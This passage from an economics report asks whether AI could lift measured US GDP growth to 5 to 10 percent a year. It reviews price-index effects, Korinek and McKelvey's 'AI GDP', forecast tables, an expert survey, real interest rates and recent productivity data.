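At first-year prices, total output is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95, or almost six times what it was. With updated prices and a steadily falling share, computing has an average weight of 3 percent. The logarithm of total output then rises by 0.03 × ln 100, or 0.138, a gain of about 15 percent, or 0.7 percent a year. Computing adds just over 1 percentage point to growth in the first year but only a quarter of a point in the last, although its own output is growing just as fast. Another hundredfold increase in computing, with its share falling to 0.2 percent, would add less than 3 percent to total output.

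According to Jones's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002), US growth in 1998 was just under 4 percent with chain-weighting but would have been 6.6 percent at fixed 1992 prices. Measured growth of 5 to 10 percent can therefore result from valuing cheap computers at old, high prices.

Measured growth can be accurate even when a product contributes less and less to it. In the example, people spend less on computing because they have already met their most urgent needs for it, so the extra computing is worth less to them. One reply to *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if more of a product remained very valuable, its price would fall more slowly and it would keep more of its weight. If the price index is right, the 15 percent is a fair estimate of how much the extra computing benefits buyers.

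In practice, computing's share of US business income has also fallen since the late 1990s, Jones and Tonetti found. Investment in computers alone fell from 1 percent of GDP in 2000 to 0.4 percent in 2015, Groshen and colleagues report. Such investment added 0.37 percentage points a year to growth in the late 1990s. If it had grown equally fast at its 2015 share of GDP, it would have added only about 0.15 points.

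### Turner's argument

Adair Turner (2025), a former chair of Britain's Financial Services Authority, thinks the hope that AI will bring a lasting rise in measured growth is "probably a delusion". He recalls that in 2000 the head of the network company Cisco predicted that the internet would let the US economy grow 5 percent a year for the foreseeable future. Turner gives two reasons why AI may disappoint in the same way.

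Much economic activity is a contest. If a law firm uses AI to check every possible precedent, and the opposing firm does the same, neither gains a lasting advantage. Marketing departments that all target their advertisements better may also gain no advantage over each other. When businesses pay for this work, it is a cost of production, so more of it doesn't raise GDP. But when a divorcing couple pays for rival lawyers, the fees count toward GDP, even if the extra work gives neither side an advantage.

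Turner gives no figure for how much activity is of this kind. If a fifth of the economy never grew because all its gains cancelled out, and the rest grew by 5 percent, total growth would be 4 percent. So contests could reduce growth substantially, but they would have to make up most of the economy to keep it near 2 percent.

The other reason is that AI may deliver large benefits almost for free. Turner imagines a drug that by 2070 gives everyone a century of perfect health and costs next to nothing to make. Healthcare took up 17.5 percent of US GDP in 2014. If the drug made all of it unnecessary, and doctors and nurses moved to other work of equal value, people would have perfect health and about 21 percent more of everything else. But if statisticians measured healthcare by counting treatments, the fall in healthcare would cancel out the rise in everything else, and GDP would not grow.

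Better price indexes could correct part of this. US statisticians have built experimental indexes that track the cost of treating a disease instead of the price of each treatment. Such an index would record the drug as a steep fall in the cost of treatment, and GDP would rise by almost a fifth. GDP would still omit the longer, healthier lives, because the indexes don't yet adjust for better results.

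Another LessWrong commenter notes that the recorded gain would also depend on the drug's first price. Statisticians would record a large gain if the drug started out very expensive and became cheaper over the years, but if it were cheap from the first day, they would have no earlier price to compare it with.

Free AI services raise the same problem on a smaller scale. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. Fewer than 4 percent of users were paying for it. Measured output can fall as people become better off, for example when good medical advice from a chatbot replaces a paid appointment.

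GDP figures also leave out harms. Turner expects AI to worsen some of the damage that earlier digital technology has done, and his column mentions the claim that this earlier technology has caused an epidemic of mental illness among young people. So welfare could also grow more slowly than GDP.

### An "AI economy" that grows 27-fold a year

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate how fast US output of AI is growing once they adjust it for quality. Anton Korinek works at the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey at the Bank of Canada. Their calculation has three steps:

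1. They use the electricity consumption of data centres to work out how many hours AI chips ran, and value those hours at the cost of renting the chips. This puts US spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.
2. They assume that half of the computing power runs models for users and half goes to research and training, because there is hardly any data on the split.
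3. They adjust for quality. The price per token of a model with a given benchmark score falls by about 97 percent a year. Models also write longer answers, so the cost of a given result falls by about 94 percent. For training, the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

A 94 percent fall in price means each dollar buys about 16 times as much as a year earlier. Spending also grows about 2.4-fold, so AI output for users grows roughly 39-fold a year. Training output grows about ninefold, and the two together grow about 24-fold. Official statisticians treat a quality-adjusted price fall of even 20 to 30 percent a year as exceptional.

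Korinek and McKelvey then picture the AI industry as an island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. They call the value it adds "AI GDP".

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI GDP in current prices | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| AI GDP in 2023 prices, adjusted for quality | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31 trillion |

The last figure is about as large as the whole US economy. But nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, just as nobody in the two-good example would have bought a hundred times as much computing at the first-year price. In current prices, AI GDP was still less than 1 percent of US GDP.

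Korinek and McKelvey calculate, as an upper bound, that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvements in AI had passed directly into finished goods and services. Growth in 2025 would then have been about 6 percent, within the range of 5 to 10 percent. The bound depends on the method. With continuously updated weights, as in the two-good example, the addition for 2025 would be about 2 points, because AI's share of GDP averaged about 0.6 percent over the year.

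The true addition is probably much smaller, because a higher benchmark score may be worth little to users. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) suggests that extra speed and power may matter a lot up to a point and much less beyond it. For example, someone who uses AI to draft emails doesn't write 16 times as many when the price falls.

Firms also buy much of this AI as an input, and GDP includes inputs only through the final products they go into. Goldman Sachs gives the example of a computer chip, which counts only when somebody buys the laptop containing it (Fortune, 2025). If AI helps a carmaker build more cars, statisticians will count the extra cars even if they get the price of AI completely wrong. They will credit too much of the gain to the carmaker and too little to the AI company, but total GDP will be right. Mistakes in the price of AI distort GDP mainly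 when households buy it, when firms count it as investment, or when it is imported or exported.

### Could statisticians miss several points of growth?

Feldstein (2017), in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income and Productivity*, argued that official figures understate growth because changes in quality are hard to measure and the value of new products is even harder to measure. Few economists dispute this, and they disagree mostly about the size of the error.

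Groshen and colleagues, who included the heads of the two agencies that produce the US figures, drew on outside estimates and put the understatement of growth at about 0.4 percentage points a year. The error was about the same in 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015, even though the internet and smartphones spread in those years. It would have to be more than seven times as large to make growth of 5 percent look like 2 percent.

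Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, tested a smaller claim of this kind. When growth in US output per hour slowed after 2004, some economists suspected that statisticians were missing the benefits of new digital products. This would explain the whole slowdown only if the statisticians had missed $2.7 trillion of output by 2015, or $8,400 per person. The largest estimate of the internet's benefits to users, which included the value of the time they spent online, was about a third of that. Productivity growth also slowed in other rich countries, and it did not slow more in those with more digital technology.

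The missing output in Syverson's test was 15 percent of GDP. If true growth were 5 percent a year and statisticians recorded 2 percent, the missing output would reach a third of measured GDP after ten years.

Korinek and McKelvey accept that past measurement errors were modest and don't claim that AI is distorting the headline figures much today. But they think AI could be different, because the benefits of earlier digital products depended on people's time and attention, whereas AI may replace labour. That is a good reason to expect larger gains, but not necessarily larger measurement errors, because most of the gains in goods that people buy would appear in the figures.

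Services are a greater worry. Landefeld and Grimm report that in 2000, US statisticians still estimated about a fifth of GDP, including education and some financial services, from costs or inputs. This method assumes almost no productivity growth. If AI raised productivity by 5 percent a year in a fifth of the economy and statisticians recorded none of it, measured growth would be 1 percentage point too low. True growth of 5 percent would look like 4 percent, a serious error, but the acceleration from 2 percent would still be visible.

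Erdil and Besiroglu expect statistical agencies to adapt, since their budgets would probably grow with the economy and their tools would improve. In an earlier adaptation, US statisticians replaced an input-based estimate of banking services with a better index, which raised measured GDP growth by 0.05 percentage points a year.

But adapting takes time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has about 20 days to turn prices into an index, and firms supply those prices voluntarily. Hedonic adjustment also works badly when products keep gaining entirely new features, as AI models do. The last big change to the treatment of research in GDP, counting it as investment, took decades from proposal to adoption.

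### Is 5 to 10 percent the right test?

Measured growth is a reasonable test of whether AI-generated ideas are speeding up production. If growth rose to 5 percent or more and stayed there, statisticians would almost certainly notice.

GDP growth is a much weaker test of living standards. AI could have done a lot for people even if growth reached only 3 percent. A cure for dementia, for example, could matter more to many families than a doubling of income. Groshen and colleagues stress that GDP was never meant to measure well-being.

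One alternative is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up a product, as The Dangerous Economist (2025) describes. A proposed extension of GDP, called GDP-B, takes a similar approach to add the value of new and free goods. Such values are hard to estimate. One well-known study implied that the official price index for cereal was about 25 percent too high because it did not account for new products such as Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, but Groshen and colleagues find that hard to believe.

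Another option is a satellite account, a separate set of figures that leaves GDP unchanged. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has published one for unpaid housework since 2012, and Korinek and McKelvey propose one for AI. The AI account would show early on how fast the industry's capacity was growing, but not how much people benefited.

Coyle and Poquiz would measure results more directly, such as how well patients recover or how much pupils learn. They also want better surveys of how people spend their time. If AI did an hour of somebody's paperwork every evening and they spent that hour with their children, a time-use survey would record the change, but GDP would stay the same.

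## What do economists, forecasters and markets expect?

Most published forecasts put growth with AI below 5 percent a year, and the exceptions mostly put it above 10. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. The academic ones include papers by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek and by Korinek and Suh. Others come from Goldman Sachs, the IMF, the OECD, the European Central Bank, the Penn Wharton Budget Model research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

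The table shows most of these forecasts. It also includes scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, long-range outlooks from the OECD and the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), and results from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Ezra Karger (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago) and colleagues. Figures with a plus sign are percentage points on top of growth without AI, and the others are total growth.

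| Source | Published | Region | Period | Growth per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | US | 10 years | +0.07 | AI affects 4.6% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton | 2025 | US | to 2035 | +0.15 | AI affects about 10% of current GDP |
| IMF | 2025 | Europe | 5 years | +0.2 | Acemoglu's method, European jobs |
| European Central Bank | 2025 | Euro area | 10 years | +0.3 | Acemoglu's method, European jobs |
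| OECD | 2025 | US and UK | 10 years | +0.4 to 1.3 | Depends on speed of adoption |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | US | 10 years after wide adoption | +1.5 | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| BIS | 2024 | Model economy | 10 years | +2.5 | AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2023 | US | 20 years | +2.8, later +1 | AI also speeds up innovation |
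| CBO and OECD outlooks | 2025–26 | US | late 2040s | 1.3% to 1.6% | Baseline projections |
| Economists in Karger's survey | 2026 | US | 2045–49 | 2.5% | Their own judgement |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2026 | US | 2029 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% | Three scenarios without probabilities |
| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | Model economy | within 20 years | about 18% | AI learns to do every task |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | World | by 2035 | 30% | The GATE model's default settings |

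Some of the added figures refer to TFP or output per hour instead of GDP, so the comparison is rough.

The low forecasts are less independent than they look. The IMF and the European Central Bank used Acemoglu's formula. The IMF and Penn Wharton kept his assumption that firms will find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of the tasks AI could do. That number comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision, not AI agents that write software. The BIS assumed, rather than estimated, that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, partly because Goldman Sachs had forecast about that much. It then calculated the effect on investment and output.

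Few of these forecasts include discoveries that AI might make, but Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's does. They suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, which raises output by 18 percent over ten years. They then permanently raise annual growth by another percentage point, because researchers become more productive too. Output nearly doubles in 20 years, which is growth of just under 3.5 percent a year.

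That permanent extra percentage point of growth is hard to reconcile with the evidence that ideas get harder to find. If returns to research are 0.35 and researchers become 30 percent more productive once, the stock of ideas eventually rises by about 10 percent. Spread over 20 years, that adds half a percentage point a year to growth, and then the boost ends. The extra growth would last only if AI kept making researchers more productive.

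No forecast in the table has sustained growth of 5 to 10 percent as its central case. Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario reaches 5.4 percent in 2029, but almost entirely because AI does existing work. Jones assumed 10 percent for a thought experiment. Among company leaders, Dario Amodei has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and Elon Musk predicted in December 2025 that growth would reach double digits within 12 to 18 months.

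Few forecasts fall in the middle, partly because of the methods behind them. Low forecasts fix the share of existing work that AI will do and add up the savings, while high forecasts let AI take over nearly all work. For growth to stay at 7 percent a year for decades, AI would have to keep taking over work, or finding ideas, fast enough to sustain that rate but not so fast that growth keeps accelerating. Even Ege Erdil, lead author of the paper on Epoch's model, doesn't personally expect growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

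### What experts expect if AI advances rapidly

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of very accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. About 3 percent of the invited experts completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting their answers for experience and region made little difference.

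Participants first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
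| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving anywhere people can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14% | 13% | 18% |

They then forecast US GDP growth, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table gives the median answers. The last column shows the typical range that participants thought 80 percent likely to contain the true figure.

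| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI | Range for 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

In the rapid scenario, AI does research far faster than people by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. Even in this scenario, the median economist expects total GDP to grow only 3.5 percent a year nearly two decades later, so growth per person would be a little lower. Only the AI experts expect growth close to 5 percent per person.

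The economists' most common reason was slow adoption, and many cited electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some worried that mass unemployment or unrest would reduce output in the rapid scenario.

Their other answers suggest that a fall in the share of adults in the labour force is a further reason. With rapid AI, they expect TFP to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, which would normally support growth in output per person of about 3.75 percent. But they expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, which would take about half a percentage point a year off growth. That loss would matter much less if machines could replace the people who left.

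There is a lot of uncertainty around the medians. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers for the rapid scenario, which implied a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 8.4 percent. Experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how fast AI would improve.

### Polls of economists

The University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center regularly polls prominent economists. In late 2025 it asked them, in *AI and Growth*, whether AI would substantially increase the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. In the US panel, 46 percent agreed or strongly agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed. The European panel gave almost the same answers.

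The question didn't define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, thought it more likely than not that productivity growth would rise by at least half a percentage point. An economist could therefore agree and still expect growth of 2.5 percent. In the comments the Kent Clark Center published, James Stock said that his answer referred to national income, which includes company profits, and that he was less sure personal incomes would grow faster.

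An earlier poll asked about AI's effect over the two decades after ten years of use. Barry Eichengreen thought that timing was about right, given how long earlier technologies took to have an effect. Richard Thaler told the Kent Clark Center he doubted that AI would do what the internet and the smartphone had not.

### What interest rates imply

Interest rates offer another test, because investors lose money if their expectations are wrong. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Interest rates then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. In the simplest model,

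r = ρ + θg

- **r** is the real interest rate, after inflation.
- **ρ** (rho) is impatience, or how much people prefer spending now to spending later.
- **g** is the expected growth of consumption per person.
- **θ** (theta) is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, a person who becomes 1 percent richer values an extra dollar 1 percent less.

With ρ at 1 percent, expected growth implies the following interest rates.

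| Expected growth | Real interest rate, θ = 1 | Real interest rate, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They point out that a serious risk of human extinction would also raise interest rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either faster growth or a serious risk of extinction, while low rates would suggest that they expect neither. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

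Real rates have risen since then. They can be read from the yields on US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. On 23 November 2026 these bonds yielded 2.58 percent for five years, 2.78 percent for ten and 3.19 percent for thirty, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the ten-year yield for 2 December as 2.91 percent. Ten-year bonds auctioned in November yielded 2.903 percent, the highest since 2002. The comparable auction a year earlier yielded 1.843 percent, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2025).

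A thirty-year yield of 3.19 percent implies expected growth of 2.2 percent a year if ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1. That is an average over the life of the bond, and investors may expect faster growth later. The three yields imply an interest rate of about 2.6 percent for the first five years, 3.0 percent for the next five and 3.4 percent for the last twenty. Even 3.4 percent implies expected growth of 2.4 percent a year.

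Current yields are compatible with investors thinking that growth of 10 percent a year is possible but unlikely. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that growth averages 10 percent for thirty years, and otherwise expect 2 percent. The thirty-year yield would then be 3.3 percent, only slightly more than the 3 percent they would accept if they were certain of slow growth. The difference is small because a bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which people would value its payments, and people who had become 20 times richer would hardly care about them. If the chance of fast growth were 25 percent, the yield would be 3.9 percent, and at 50 percent it would be 5 percent.

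### Why yields may mislead

Real yields on ten-year bonds have risen by about a percentage point in a year, but the increase may have little to do with AI. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) attributes high real yields to nominal yields rising faster than inflation expectations. The Federal Reserve is fighting inflation of 3.8 percent, and investors expect it to raise rates in December.

Many estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real rate once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) measures how four estimates changed during the three-day windows around major AI releases. They fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, but should have risen if hopes for AI had caused the increase since 2020. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of that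 increase, and most of it remains unexplained.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 releases from four AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025 and found the same pattern. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

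Taken literally, the formula implies that investors respond to good news about AI by expecting slower growth. With θ at 2, a fall of 0.1 points in yields implies a drop of about 0.05 points in expected growth. Investors may also have become less worried about extinction. But Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations compatible with hopes of faster growth. AI may shift wealth towards rich households, which save a larger share of it. It may also improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer. Greater uncertainty could also lead people to save more, although Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of that effect.

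Standard models can also predict a much larger rise in rates than the formula does. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that wealthier households will control more of the AI labour once it arrives. In the model, people compete to build up wealth before then, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent. Actual rates have not come close to that level, so investors either don't expect such a future or don't prepare for it in the way the model assumes.

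A further objection matters particularly for growth from new ideas. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can take different forms. If growth only gave people more of what they already have, extra money would be worth less to them in the future. But if they expected a drug that adds 20 healthy years to their lives and may be expensive, they would have a good reason to save, and interest rates could fall even as growth sped up.

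Federal Reserve officials also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr raised his estimate of the natural rate because he expects AI to increase productivity and the demand for capital. Kevin Warsh, the current chair, argues that AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* reports that almost 60 percent of 45 economists polled in early 2026 thought AI would change the natural rate by less than 0.2 points over two years.

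High yields wouldn't be strong evidence of faster growth ahead either. The economics writer Matthew Klein notes that real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s. The ten-year real yield peaked at 4.41 percent in January 2000. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, that implied growth of 3.4 percent a year, but growth over the following decade was far lower.

### Do forecasters underestimate AI?

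In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most were too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

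This is a good reason to give the rapid scenario more than the 14 percent that economists gave it. But it doesn't follow that their growth forecasts are equally wrong. If the economists became certain of the rapid scenario, their median forecast for the late 2040s would rise only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. It would reach 5 percent only if they also changed their minds about how such AI affects the economy, which Todd's scores don't measure.

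Revenue is also a poor guide to growth. It measures what customers pay for AI but leaves out how much more they produce with it. $100 billion in revenue is about 0.3 percent of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

So far GDP has grown about as fast as economists expected, although AI has improved much faster. US growth averaged about 2.4 percent over the four quarters to September 2026, close to the 2.5 percent that the survey's economists forecast for 2025 to 2029. That supports their view that AI takes a long time to affect output. But we can't judge from this whether they are right about the 2040s, because nobody has a track record of forecasting an economy with AI as capable as in the rapid scenario.

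### What the latest figures show

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Quarterly figures are volatile, and statisticians often revise them. They raised the second-quarter estimate from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. The revised full-year growth figures are 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

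Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. AI can't explain all of this increase, because the period began three years before ChatGPT was released. Even if AI had caused the whole 0.7-point increase, that would be less than a quarter of the 3 extra points needed to raise growth from 2 to 5 percent.

There is no agreed estimate of how much AI has contributed to the productivity improvement. Goldman Sachs found that the improvement was concentrated in technology and related fields such as research, engineering and consulting, where AI is especially useful. The bank thought it was too early to credit AI with all of the gain, according to Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*. These industries also benefit from earlier investments in software, cloud computing and online sales.

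Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect the share to fall if machines were taking over people's work, but it was declining long before generative AI.

Spending on data centres also counts towards GDP, but it adds to growth only while it keeps rising. The $697 billion rise in yearly US investment in AI hardware since 2022, spread over four years, could have added at most about half a percentage point a year to growth. The true contribution is smaller because many of the chips are imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If companies kept building data centres at today's pace, construction would add nothing further to growth, and any lasting gain would have to come from what people do with the computing power.
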